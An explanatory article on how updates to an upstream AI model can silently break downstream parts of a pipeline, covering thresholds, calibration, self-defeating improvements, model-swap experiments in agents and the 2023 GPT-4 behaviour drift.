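# Detecting silent breakage in AI pipelines when an upstream model is updated

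## Pipelines built on models that change

Many AI systems are pipelines, in which a model's output goes to another model, a rule or a person. A company might use one model to score each customer-support ticket for urgency, a rule to send the high-scoring tickets to staff, and a language model to draft replies to the rest. A part that produces an output is upstream of the parts that use it, and those parts are downstream of it. The point where an output passes from one part to the next is an interface, which has a format (such as a number between 0 and 1), a scale and a meaning.

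Silent breakage is a loss of correct behaviour that raises no error and leaves outputs looking valid. It can occur in the downstream parts of a pipeline when someone retrains or replaces the upstream model. For example, the model's scores may still lie between 0 and 1, but a rule that uses them to choose which tickets go to staff now picks the wrong ones. This can happen even when the update makes the upstream model better on its own tests. In some of these cases, known as self-defeating improvements, the downstream model stays worse even after its owners retrain it.

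Chains of models are common. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 popular open-source projects that reuse pre-trained models published by others. More than half of the projects (52.6%) used several such models, and in half of them a pre-trained model interacted with another model, for instance by supplying it with features or evaluating its output. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents, systems in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. Of the deployed agents, 59% coordinated more than one model, and 92.5% mainly served human users, so the chain usually ended with a person. These survey figures are a rough guide, because the respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks.

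### Why the upstream model changes

Some updates are the operator's own choice. A team retrains a model when its training data is out of date. It may also fine-tune a model, by training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task, or compress it to save money, for example by storing its parameters at lower precision. A team can also change a language model's behaviour without changing the model, by rewriting the standing instructions sent with each request (the prompt).

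The serving software that prepares inputs and runs the model changes too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* recorded a fix for an image-encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released three days earlier. Both models kept their names after the fix. OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

Other updates come from a provider, on the provider's schedule. Agents ran on closed models in 17 of the 20 deployments that Pan and colleagues studied through interviews. OpenAI will shut down its older models gpt-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026 and recommends gpt-6.1-sol in place of both. It normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models. When it shuts down a model, any fine-tuned versions also become unavailable. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page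 lists a minimum notice of 60 days. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, two months after announcing the retirement.

Requests to a retired model fail, so a retirement is easy to notice, but the differences between the old model and its replacement raise no error. A model change is even harder to notice when a pipeline calls an alias, a fixed name that the provider points at whichever model is current, because the upstream model changes while the pipeline's code stays the same. OpenAI moved its alias chat-latest to a new version in August 2026 and again in October, and recommends other models for production use. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running beside new ones, because they had fitted their prompts and tests to the old behaviour and newer models could break the workflow.

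### Components without a specification

Engineers routinely replace parts of ordinary software, and they can do so safely when each part has a specification, which is a precise description of its inputs, outputs and expected behaviour. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) divides this into a statement of what the component should do and a means of checking whether a given output is right. Its example is a database, where the query optimiser looks for an efficient way to run a query and must never alter the result. An engineer can therefore swap in a new optimiser, check that the results are the same, and leave the rest of the database alone.

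Nobody can write the equivalent for an urgency classifier. Staff can label examples, but no rule correctly classifies every possible ticket. If one did, the company would program it and do without the model. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015), an account by Google engineers of the burden of maintaining such systems, makes the general point that people need machine learning exactly where they cannot express the desired behaviour in code without relying on data.

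The contrast with ordinary software is one of degree. Stoica and colleagues concede that most everyday programs work well enough with tests that cover only the common cases. Code libraries can also break silently. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of research on software updates, cites a finding that changed default settings in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, can shift a model's accuracy by up to 77 percentage points without raising an error. The review also points out that metrics such as accuracy provide a natural way to measure learned models. But measuring accuracy requires the correct answers, and *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2021) observes that in deployed systems these often arrive late or for only a few predictions. Accuracy is also an average, so it can rise while particular cases go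 wrong.

Sculley and colleagues use the term "entanglement" for the way a learned model's inputs depend on one another. Suppose a downstream model uses twenty signals, one of which is an upstream model's score. If the distribution of that score changes, retraining may also change the weights of the other nineteen. They summarize this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The problem also affects systems that combine the outputs of several models. Improving one model can lower the accuracy of the whole system if its remaining errors coincide more often with those of the other models.

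A correction cascade starts when a team has a model for one problem, needs one for a slightly different problem, and takes the shortcut of training a small second model to correct the first one's output. Later, a third model corrects the second. Each correction is fitted to the errors of the model beneath it and stays in place after someone fixes those errors. For example, if an upstream model forecasts double the true delivery time, a second model may learn to halve the forecast. Once engineers fix the first model, the pipeline forecasts half the true time. Sculley and colleagues warn that a cascade can end in a deadlock, where improving any single component harms the system.

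The same paper uses the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. This can happen when other teams build on outputs saved in logs and files. For example, a staffing planner might read the daily count of urgent tickets from a log that the classifier's owners believe nobody uses. The owners cannot test an update against a consumer they don't know about. Written records are often sparse. Only 21.2% of the projects that Yasmin and colleagues examined documented their pre-trained models outside the code. Sculley and colleagues explain how such failures arise, but they argue from experience at Google, report no experiments and don't estimate how often the failures occur.

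### What an update can move at an interface

An update can change a model's output format, score scale, and mix of outputs, as well as which cases it gets wrong and how much information its outputs carry.

Format changes are the easiest to picture. If the new version writes "Urgent" where the old one wrote "urgent", a rule that looks for the exact lower-case word sends every ticket to the drafting model. Developers can often prevent this kind of error by forcing the model's output into a fixed schema. But as Stoica and colleagues note, a schema typically governs an output's syntax, not its meaning.

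A model update can change what a score means without changing its format. OpenAI runs a moderation service that scores text and images for categories of harmful content. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a version whose scores are calibrated to reflect the likelihood that content belongs to a category. A cut-off chosen for the previous model's scores may not mean the same thing when applied to the new ones. OpenAI plans further upgrades to the underlying model and warns customers that policies relying on the scores may need recalibration.

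The mix of outputs, or interface distribution, is how often each label or score occurs. A model that sorts tickets into billing, technical and other might assign "other" twice as often after an update. Every label would still be valid, but the team that handles those tickets would have twice the work.

An update can also fix some errors while introducing others. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new language models across five updates within model families. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. Yet on MBPP, a set of programming problems, each new version failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems its predecessor had solved. Flips also occurred on easy questions. On a multiple-choice question about the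 loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 picked the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, and its successor Qwen3 picked the howler monkey. A downstream component that depended on the flipped answers would perform worse after the update, even though average accuracy had improved.

Finally, an output can include less information than before. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it told migrating customers that the model does not support log probabilities, which measure how probable each piece of generated text was under the model. A pipeline that used them to send doubtful answers to a person would need another signal.

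### Measuring a classifier: the ticket example

Suppose that the support pipeline receives 10,000 tickets a day, of which 10% are urgent. The classifier gives each ticket a score, and a rule flags the tickets that score at or above a threshold, a fixed cut-off. The true-positive rate is the share of urgent tickets that the classifier flags, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of routine tickets that it flags, here 10%. Together the two rates are the classifier's operating point. A confusion matrix sets out the same facts as counts, with the true classes in rows and the classifier's decisions in columns:

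| | Flagged, goes to staff | Not flagged, language model drafts a reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Routine | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,800 | 8,200 | 10,000 |

Staff therefore receive 18% of all tickets. If p is the share of urgent tickets, the flagged share is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, or 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Half of the tickets staff receive are routine, because routine tickets outnumber urgent ones nine to one. The classifier's accuracy is 90%, the same as that of a classifier that flags nothing.

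A lower threshold flags more urgent tickets but also more routine ones. To compare classifiers without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a random urgent ticket scores above a random routine one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Only the order of the scores matters. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and an update halves every score. The AUC doesn't change, but no ticket can reach the threshold, so all 1,000 urgent tickets go to the language model. Sculley and colleagues single out thresholds because engineers often set them by hand, and an old setting may be invalid once the model has updated on new data.

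A classifier is calibrated when its scores match the frequencies they are supposed to express. For example, about 80% of the tickets it scores at 0.8 turn out to be urgent. If the old scores were calibrated, the halved ones are not, though they rank tickets just as well. Conversely, a classifier that gave every ticket a score of 0.1 would be perfectly calibrated in this pipeline, where 10% of tickets are urgent, but useless for sorting them.

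### Three kinds of distribution shift

All these figures can also change because the tickets change, even if the classifier stays the same. A distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data it receives later. Shankar and Parameswaran remark that definitions of the various shifts often conflict. Researchers usually distinguish the shifts in terms of X, the input (here the text of a ticket), and Y, the true class.

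In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and class, P(Y|X), stays the same. Shankar and Parameswaran illustrate it with a model that predicts whether a New York taxi rider will tip more than 20%. On New Year's Eve, many more rides take place near Times Square, but the kind of ride that earns a good tip is the same as before. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) itself, as when riders in a recession take the same trips but tip less. In label shift, the classes become more or less common but the examples within each class look the same, so P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. This would happen if urgent tickets rose from 10% to 15% of the total in a busy week but were worded like earlier urgent tickets.

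An upstream update can closely resemble one of these shifts for a downstream part, whose inputs are the upstream model's outputs. Those inputs can change even when customers write exactly what they wrote before.

Now the company installs a new version of the ticket classifier and leaves the threshold alone. The flagged share goes from 18% to 26%, so 2,600 tickets a day reach staff. No error message appears, and nobody has labelled any of the new tickets yet, so the company can't tell from the flagged share alone why it rose. If customers still send 1,000 urgent tickets a day, at least 700 of the 800 extra flagged tickets must be routine, since the old version missed only 100 urgent ones. If more urgent tickets are coming in, the new version may be working as well as the old one did.

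## Why improving one model can worsen the whole system

The pipeline could get worse even if the company knew that its new ticket classifier was better than the old one. The simplest cause, which is also behind correction cascades, is a downstream correction that stays in place after the error it was fitted to is gone.

Suppose the same company has a model that estimates how many minutes of work each ticket needs, and its estimates are 10 minutes too high on average. A downstream model uses them to make forecasts for planning staff shifts, and has learned to subtract 10 minutes from each estimate. Once engineers remove the upstream bias, the forecasts are 10 minutes too low per ticket.

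Suppose the estimates also have a random error with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the squared standard deviation, so it falls from 10² + 4² = 116 to 16 for the upstream estimates but rises from 16 to 116 for the downstream forecasts.

Retraining the downstream model brings the forecasts back to 16, because a constant shift destroys no information and the model can learn to stop correcting the estimates. The damage lasts until someone notices and retrains. If the downstream part is instead a hand-written rule, or a planner used to subtracting ten minutes, someone has to change the rule or tell the planner.

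### Harm that remains after retraining

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies the harder case, in which retraining does not help. It models a machine-learning system as a network of models that pass outputs forward, never in a loop. Each model has a fixed test set and a test loss, which is lower when the model does better. An update counts as an improvement if it does not raise the updated model's own test loss. The improvement is self-defeating if at least one downstream model then has a higher test loss than before, even after its owners retrain it on the new outputs with the same learning algorithm.

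This definition assumes that engineers train the models separately. Joint training, which also uses downstream errors to adjust the upstream model, would prevent some of the harm, but Wu and colleagues list reasons why it is often impractical. The upstream model may belong to a cloud provider, or it may feed thousands of downstream models with conflicting requirements. Some kinds of model, such as decision trees, cannot be adjusted in this way.

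To find where the harm comes from, they break down the downstream model's expected loss. The breakdown compares four predictors for the downstream task, each at least as bad as the one above it. The error rates here are invented for illustration:

| Predictor for the downstream task | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, with the original input | 2% | 2% |
| Best possible, with only what the upstream model passes on | 4% | 3% |
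| Best of the downstream model's type (say, linear), with the same outputs | 5% | 7% |
| The downstream model as actually trained | 6% | 8% |

The gap between the top two rows is the upstream error, the gap between the middle two is the downstream approximation error, and the gap between the bottom two is the downstream estimation error. These errors add up to the total gap between the trained model and the best possible one. In this example, the update lowers the upstream error from 2 points to 1, so the outputs hold more useful information. But the approximation error rises from 1 point to 4, and the pipeline gets worse.

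Upstream error rises when the outputs become less useful for the downstream task, whatever downstream model uses them. One cause is loss mismatch, where the upstream test penalises errors that don't matter downstream or misses errors that do. Another is distribution mismatch, where the upstream test concentrates on cases that matter little downstream. Wu and colleagues give the example of an image model that may get better at separating cats from dogs by representing all dogs in nearly the same way. Those representations then contain less of the information a downstream model needs to tell dog breeds apart, and retraining the downstream model cannot restore it. They also cite earlier work in which some training techniques improved image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard test, but made the classifiers' features less useful for other recognition tasks.

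Approximation error rises when the upstream model's outputs are still useful but the downstream model is the wrong type to use them. In the paper's illustration, the upstream model predicts a position on a plane for each example, and the downstream model must separate red examples from green ones with a straight line. The new upstream model places the points closer to their true positions, which are harder to separate with a straight line than the old, inaccurate ones. For instance, if the red points really surround the green ones, a faulty model that pushes all the red points to one side makes them easier to separate with a straight line. A more flexible downstream model could benefit from the correction.

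Estimation error occurs when a good enough downstream model of the right type exists, but training does not find it. In the paper's second illustration, which also uses points on a plane, the downstream model can draw a curved (quadratic) boundary but has only six labelled examples to learn from. After the upstream update, the best boundary is more complicated, and six examples are too few to find it. More labels would help. The harm in the staff-planning example also counts as estimation error until someone retrains the downstream model, since a model of the same type could use the new estimates perfectly well.

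### Two upstream models that depend on each other

When a downstream model uses the outputs of two upstream models, the best version of one depends on the other. Wu and colleagues therefore split the upstream error further into two parts. The compatibility error is the loss that occurs because the second upstream model is not the best match for the first. The excess upstream error is the loss that would remain even with the best match. Replacing the first model changes what the best match would be, so the existing second model can become a worse match even if it stays the same.

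Suppose 10 of 100 tickets are urgent. Model A flags all 10 and 20 routine tickets. Model B flags the same 10 and 8 different routine tickets. A downstream model that accepts a ticket as urgent only when both flag it makes no mistakes. Now a new version of A flags the 10 urgent tickets and the same 8 routine ones as B. A's errors have fallen from 20 to 8, but the pipeline's have risen from 0 to 8. Retraining the downstream model cannot fix this, because A and B now give the same answer on every ticket and it has no other input.

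One of the paper's two illustrations of compatibility error works this way. In the other, two upstream models make errors that cancel out, and replacing one of them with a model that makes no errors on its own task makes the whole system worse. This can happen only if the upstream and downstream tasks have different right answers. Otherwise, a retrained downstream model could copy the perfect upstream model.

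Language models also tend to share more errors as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, more accurate models pick the same wrong answer more often. So do models that share a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models become more similar as they become more capable, even after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. In a pipeline where one language model checks another, an upgrade may therefore make the check less independent.

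An upgrade that makes two models' errors more correlated can still be worthwhile if it improves accuracy enough. If each model is wrong about a share p of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong about p² + ρp(1 − p) of those claims. Two models with 20% error and no correlation both miss 4% of false claims. If upgrades cut each model's error to 10% but raise the correlation to 0.25, both miss 3.25%. At a correlation of 0.4, both miss 4.6%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of language models judging the same claims. Reading the models' internal states instead of their answers reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The improvement came from accuracy alone, since the errors were at least as correlated as before.

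### An experiment with cars and pedestrians

Wu and colleagues looked for self-defeating improvements in the kind of detection system that self-driving cars might use. Two side-by-side cameras photograph a street. An upstream model estimates each pixel's disparity, which is how far the same point shifts between the two images. Nearby points shift more than distant ones, so a fixed formula can convert disparity into depth, which is used to build a 3D point cloud. One downstream model uses the images and the point cloud to detect cars, and another uses them to detect pedestrians. Wu and colleagues tried two detector designs for each task, Point-RCNN (P-RCNN) and Frustum PointNet, on KITTI, a public dataset of street scenes.

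The old and new upstream models had the same design, but the old one was trained to minimise depth error and the new one to minimise disparity error. The upstream test also measured disparity error, which fell by about 5%, from 1.28 to 1.21.

The researchers scored the detectors by average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms (100 is perfect). A detection counts only if its box overlaps the true box enough. They measured this overlap in three dimensions (AP3D) and from above (AP-BEV, for "bird's-eye view"). The last column gives the detectors' results with the true disparities instead of a model's estimates.

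| Task, detector and measure | Old upstream model | New upstream model | Change | True disparities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, P-RCNN, AP3D | 39.91 | 38.75 | −1.16 | 68.06 |
| Cars, P-RCNN, AP-BEV | 50.34 | 49.30 | −1.04 | 78.43 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet, AP3D | 33.64 | 32.78 | −0.86 | 55.46 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet, AP-BEV | 43.79 | 42.77 | −1.02 | 67.35 |
| Pedestrians, P-RCNN, AP3D | 34.42 | 27.64 | −6.78 | 55.19 |
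| Pedestrians, P-RCNN, AP-BEV | 38.51 | 31.47 | −7.04 | 63.00 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet, AP3D | 43.02 | 43.10 | +0.08 | 62.16 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet, AP-BEV | 50.49 | 48.29 | −2.20 | 65.92 |

Seven of the eight figures fell, but only P-RCNN's pedestrian results fell by much. The losses for cars are about one point each, and the figures have no margins of error, so any one of these losses could be chance. Frustum PointNet detected pedestrians in three dimensions as well as before. In the last column, perfect disparities raise every score by at least 15 points, so the detectors do benefit from better disparities in general.

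The car and pedestrian results probably have different causes. Depth equals a constant divided by disparity, so the same disparity error causes a much larger depth error for distant points. If the constant is 400, a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and underestimating this by one pixel moves the point to 10.3 metres. A point 40 metres away has a disparity of 10 pixels, and the same error moves it to 44.4 metres. Training on depth error therefore pushed the old model to be accurate about distant points, while the new model's training put less emphasis on them. Within 20 metres, the new model reduced the disparity error from 1.32 to 1.21. Beyond that, the error rose from about 1.11 to 1.20. The overall average still improved because most of the measured points were close to the cameras.

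Most cars in the data were relatively far away, where the new model was worse. Wu and colleagues attribute the decline in car detection to upstream error, because the new training objective focused on points that mattered less for finding cars.

This can't explain the loss for pedestrians, because the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new model was better. But the detectors had trained on pedestrians at all distances. The researchers suggest that the noisier point clouds of distant pedestrians made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like, which would be an approximation or estimation error. They checked this by training the detectors only on pedestrians within 20 metres. With this training, replacing the old upstream model with the new one raised P-RCNN's AP3D from 30.53 to 34.20 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.10 to 46.14. Both detectors' scores also improved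 when measured from above.

For P-RCNN, though, the repair only brought the result back to about where it started. It reached 34.20, compared with 34.42 using the old upstream model and all the training data. Frustum PointNet did gain from the two changes together, going from 43.02 to 46.14.

### Swapping one model in a language-model system

Researchers have since run many comparable swaps in systems built on language models, with mixed results. The clearest successes come from search agents, which are language models that answer questions by calling a search tool. The tool relies on a retriever, which ranks documents by how well they match a query. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaced BM25, an older word-matching method, with the neural retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Tested alone on 830 hard questions, the new retriever put 14.5% of the relevant evidence in its top five results, against 1.2%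 for BM25. All ten language models answered more questions correctly with the new retriever, with gains ranging from 6.5 percentage points for Search-R1 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 went from 55.9% to 70.1%. The study paired two models with all five of its retrievers, and for both models the retrievers ranked in the same order by final accuracy as they did when tested alone. *AgentIR* (2026) reports a similar gain on the same benchmark for another agent, Tongyi-DR, which went from 34.0% with BM25 to 48.7% with a smaller Qwen3 retriever.

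A better upstream model also improved the whole system in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026). In that system, a small model processes every video frame and passes some to a larger model in the cloud. Choosing a better small model raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points regardless of the cloud model.

Upgrading one model can make a system much more accurate but its stated confidence less reliable. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, a better retriever raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 from 49.3% to 63.5%, but the calibration error of o3's stated confidence also rose, from 12.6% to 16.8%. After the upgrade, a rule that sends low-confidence answers to a person would have been worse at picking out the answers that needed review.

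These retriever swaps were also very large upgrades. Smaller upgrades may not improve the system as reliably, because a retriever's usual test does not quite measure how useful the documents are to the language model. A retriever typically scores each document separately, but the language model reads the whole set. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, 2026) tested this with questions about invented facts, so that the model could not answer from memory. Adding duplicates or paraphrases of a document made no significant difference, whereas a diverse set of documents improved the correctness of answers by 17% to 47%. An update that ranks five near-copies of the best document at the top could therefore score well on the retriever's own test but help the whole system very little. This is an example of loss mismatch, which *Optimas* (2025) addresses by learning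 a separate score for each component, designed so that raising it also raises the performance of the whole system.

Better retrievers also make more misleading mistakes. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave language models passages that did not contain the answer to a question, told them to abstain in such cases, and measured how likely they were to answer anyway. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the retriever's results, made the irrelevant passages near the top more likely to draw an answer. Irrelevant passages that a stronger retrieval system ranks highly also tend to mislead the model that reads them. In the *BrowseComp-Plus* swaps, the extra relevant documents evidently outweighed any such effect.

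Sometimes an upstream improvement has no visible effect until another component changes. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, built a two-step system in which one model finds a question in a long table and another answers it. Each question asked for a number plus the value of "10.9 > 10.11". When GPT-4o mini handled both steps, switching the first to Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not improve the final answers. Claude found the right question every time, but GPT-4o mini still got the sum wrong in the second step. Using Claude for the first step and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the second gave 100% accuracy, while the best single model used for both steps gave 30%. A team that judged the first upgrade only by final accuracy would have rejected it.

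Chen and colleagues argue that improving one component while the others stay fixed often improves the whole system. Their method for choosing a model for each component gained 5 to 70 points over using one model throughout. But their proof that the method finds the best combination assumes that a better model in one position never harms the components in other positions. They acknowledge that this assumption, which self-defeating improvements violate, does not always hold in practice.

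*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) varied the size of the helper models that carry out subtasks for a coordinating model. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, a coordinator with 8 billion parameters scored 23.0, 23.0 and 23.6 with helpers of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters. With a larger coordinator, the scores were 22.4, 21.2 and 23.6. The drop from 22.4 to 21.2 is too small to show that better helpers made the system worse, but replacing the smallest helpers with ones almost twenty times larger raised the scores by only 0.6 and 1.2 points.

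### Replacing the main model of an agent

An agent's main language model is upstream of its harness, the code that parses the model's replies, runs its tool calls and decides what to do next. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 in several existing agents for scientific research. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 in ReAct, a simple general-purpose agent, raised its overall score from 39.4 to 44.0. On a test of running code from research projects, its score rose from 16.3 to 41.1. More specialised agents did not benefit in the same way. Smolagents Coder, which acts by writing code, scored 3.6 on that test with GPT-5 and 11.7 with the older Claude Sonnet 4. An agent for answering questions about scientific papers scored 85.9 with GPT-5 and 86.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.

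Bragg and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 harms several specialised agents, and suggest that its developers may have tuned it for workflows like ReAct's. The evidence is weaker than this implies, since the confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons. The result also depends on which older model GPT-5 is compared with. Smolagents Coder scored slightly lower overall with GPT-5 (37.5) than with Claude Sonnet 4 (38.1), but much higher than with OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.1 (32.8).

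*AgentSPEX* (2026) comes closer to a routine update, as it replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 in three coding agents. The test was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software issues to resolve. All three agents did worse, but by very different amounts:

| Agent | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Change | Change in issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 76.8% | 75.6% | −1.2 | −6 |
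| Live-SWE-agent | 78.0% | 71.2% | −6.8 | −34 |
| AgentSPEX | 77.2% | 77.0% | −0.2 | −1 |

Only Live-SWE-agent's loss is clearly larger than chance would produce. The study did not test the two models outside the agents, so it can't show that Opus 4.6 was the better model for this task. It shows that how much the same update reduces performance can depend heavily on the harness. The researchers' own agent had the smallest loss, but it could still have negative flips even though its average barely changed.

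Some of these losses may have simple causes, such as code that misreads the new model's output format. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an agent system for research groups, reports that adding a model from a different family required changes to the harness, while adding a second model from the same family did not. It advises users to inspect every part that interprets the model's output format, including the code that reads tool calls and the code that scores answers, before trusting any result from a new model.

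The *AstaBench* and *AgentSPEX* comparisons put different models into otherwise unchanged agents. They therefore do not test for self-defeating improvements, where the loss must persist after the downstream parts have adapted. The losses they found may be more like the one in the staff-planning example, and rewriting the prompts or the parsing code might remove them. None of these language-model experiments repeated the full test, in which Wu and colleagues measured an upstream gain, retrained the downstream model and measured a downstream loss.

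They also do not establish how often upstream gains carry through, because the swaps were not drawn from the updates that working pipelines receive. On average, better models do make better systems. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and agent designs, and found that scores rose steadily with the models' general capability. But most of its comparisons changed the model throughout the system rather than in one position. A statistical model that accounted for capability, the task and how the agents were organised also explained only 37% of the variation in scores among combinations not used to fit it. General capability is therefore a poor basis for predicting what an update will do to a particular pipeline.

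Operators can check whether a new model worsens the system by replacing only that model and measuring the whole pipeline. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), which describes twelve months of running such systems for businesses, reports that measuring each model's speed and error rate separately missed problems in the system as a whole. Teams began replacing one model at a time, which let them isolate the effect of each change. The average time needed to improve a model fell from two or three weeks to two or three days.

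## Recorded failures after upstream changes

Unlike researchers who replace a model in an experiment and measure the result at once, the operators of a working system may not know that anything changed. Few detailed accounts of failures after upstream changes are public, and most come from companies explaining a fault to customers who had already complained. The best accounts concern language models and the software that runs them.

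### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

In 2023, OpenAI offered customers two dated versions of GPT-4, one from March and one from June. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared their answers to the same questions, and did the same for two versions of GPT-3.5. All four versions have since been superseded.

The researchers tested GPT-4 on 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and asked for only the code. They submitted each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge, which runs the code against a set of tests. GPT-4 passed on 52% of the problems in March and 10% in June.

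Many readers took this to mean that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that a model's capability (what it can do) differs from its behaviour (what it does in response to a given prompt). Developers regularly fine-tune chatbots, which can change behaviour a great deal while capability stays much the same. The June version of GPT-4 had started adding text around its code, and the first version of the study counted such replies as failures without checking whether the code was correct.

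A later version of the study includes that check. In the example it gives, the June reply had three quotation marks and the word "python" in front of the code and three more marks after it, probably so that a chat window would display the text as code. A Python program cannot run with these marks in it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed all the text that was not code and submitted the programs again:

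| Version | Passed as written | Passed with the extra text removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

The extra text therefore explains all of GPT-4's fall, which was an interface failure. The June version solved 35 of the 50 problems, up from 26 in March, but the judge could not run 30 of those 35 solutions as submitted. With so few problems, the rise could be chance, but nothing in the figures suggests a lost ability. A pipeline that already stripped such text, as one built for GPT-3.5 would have needed to, would have produced more working solutions after the June update.

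An even smaller format change had a larger effect. The researchers gave GPT-4 the abstracts of 200 papers and asked it to answer yes or no in square brackets. By their count, it followed the instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version still used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer, which would break any case-sensitive rule downstream.

The study's mathematics results are harder to interpret. In the first version, Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested whether GPT-4 could identify 500 numbers as prime or not, and all of them were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June one nearly always answered "composite". They concluded that both were equally bad at the task. Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composite numbers to their test, and accuracy still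 fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June.

The two results are compatible because the two teams tested different composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor chose products of two primes with no factor below 30, so that no shortcut would work. The other team drew composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, a range in which more than half of composites are even. The March version could recognise many of these easy cases, and guessing "prime" for the rest gave it a good score.

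The earlier version wrote out its steps, as the prompt asked. The June version ignored that request, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou left the request out, the two versions' accuracy differed much less (59.6% against 51.0%). On a second task, counting numbers with a certain arithmetical property, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with the request but rose from 27.0% to 32.0% without it. Customers' prompts that relied on this request no longer worked.

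The same update improved a different pipeline. An agent built with LangChain, a software framework, used GPT-4 to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Its answers matched the correct ones 1.2% of the time with the March version and 37.8% with the June version. In one March failure, GPT-4 found the right answer but did not use the format the agent expected, so the agent reported that it could not parse the output. With GPT-3.5, the same agent's match rate fell by almost 9 percentage points between March and June.

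The study compared versions in a laboratory, so it doesn't record how long any customer's pipeline stayed broken. Users had complained for a couple of months that GPT-4 was getting worse, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people also notice more of a chatbot's limitations as they use it more. Standard tests would have given little warning, since an earlier project that recorded ChatGPT's answers over time had found that most shifts on common benchmarks were below 5%.

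The update also caused negative flips, in which a correct answer became wrong. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Negative flips made up at least 4.2% of all the questions, because accuracy fell by that much. They made up at most 8.2%, which would mean that the other 4.0% of answers that changed went from wrong to right.

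### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

OpenAI labelled its two versions of GPT-4 with different dates, but in the summer of 2025 some of Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers with no change of name. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces this to three overlapping faults in the hardware and software that run the models.

The routing fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending 0.8% of ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming version of the model that could take much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers made the fault worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

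The token-corruption fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured its TPUs, which are chips designed by Google. Claude writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on how probable it is. The misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the text. Some users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answers, and some of the code Claude wrote contained obvious syntax errors.

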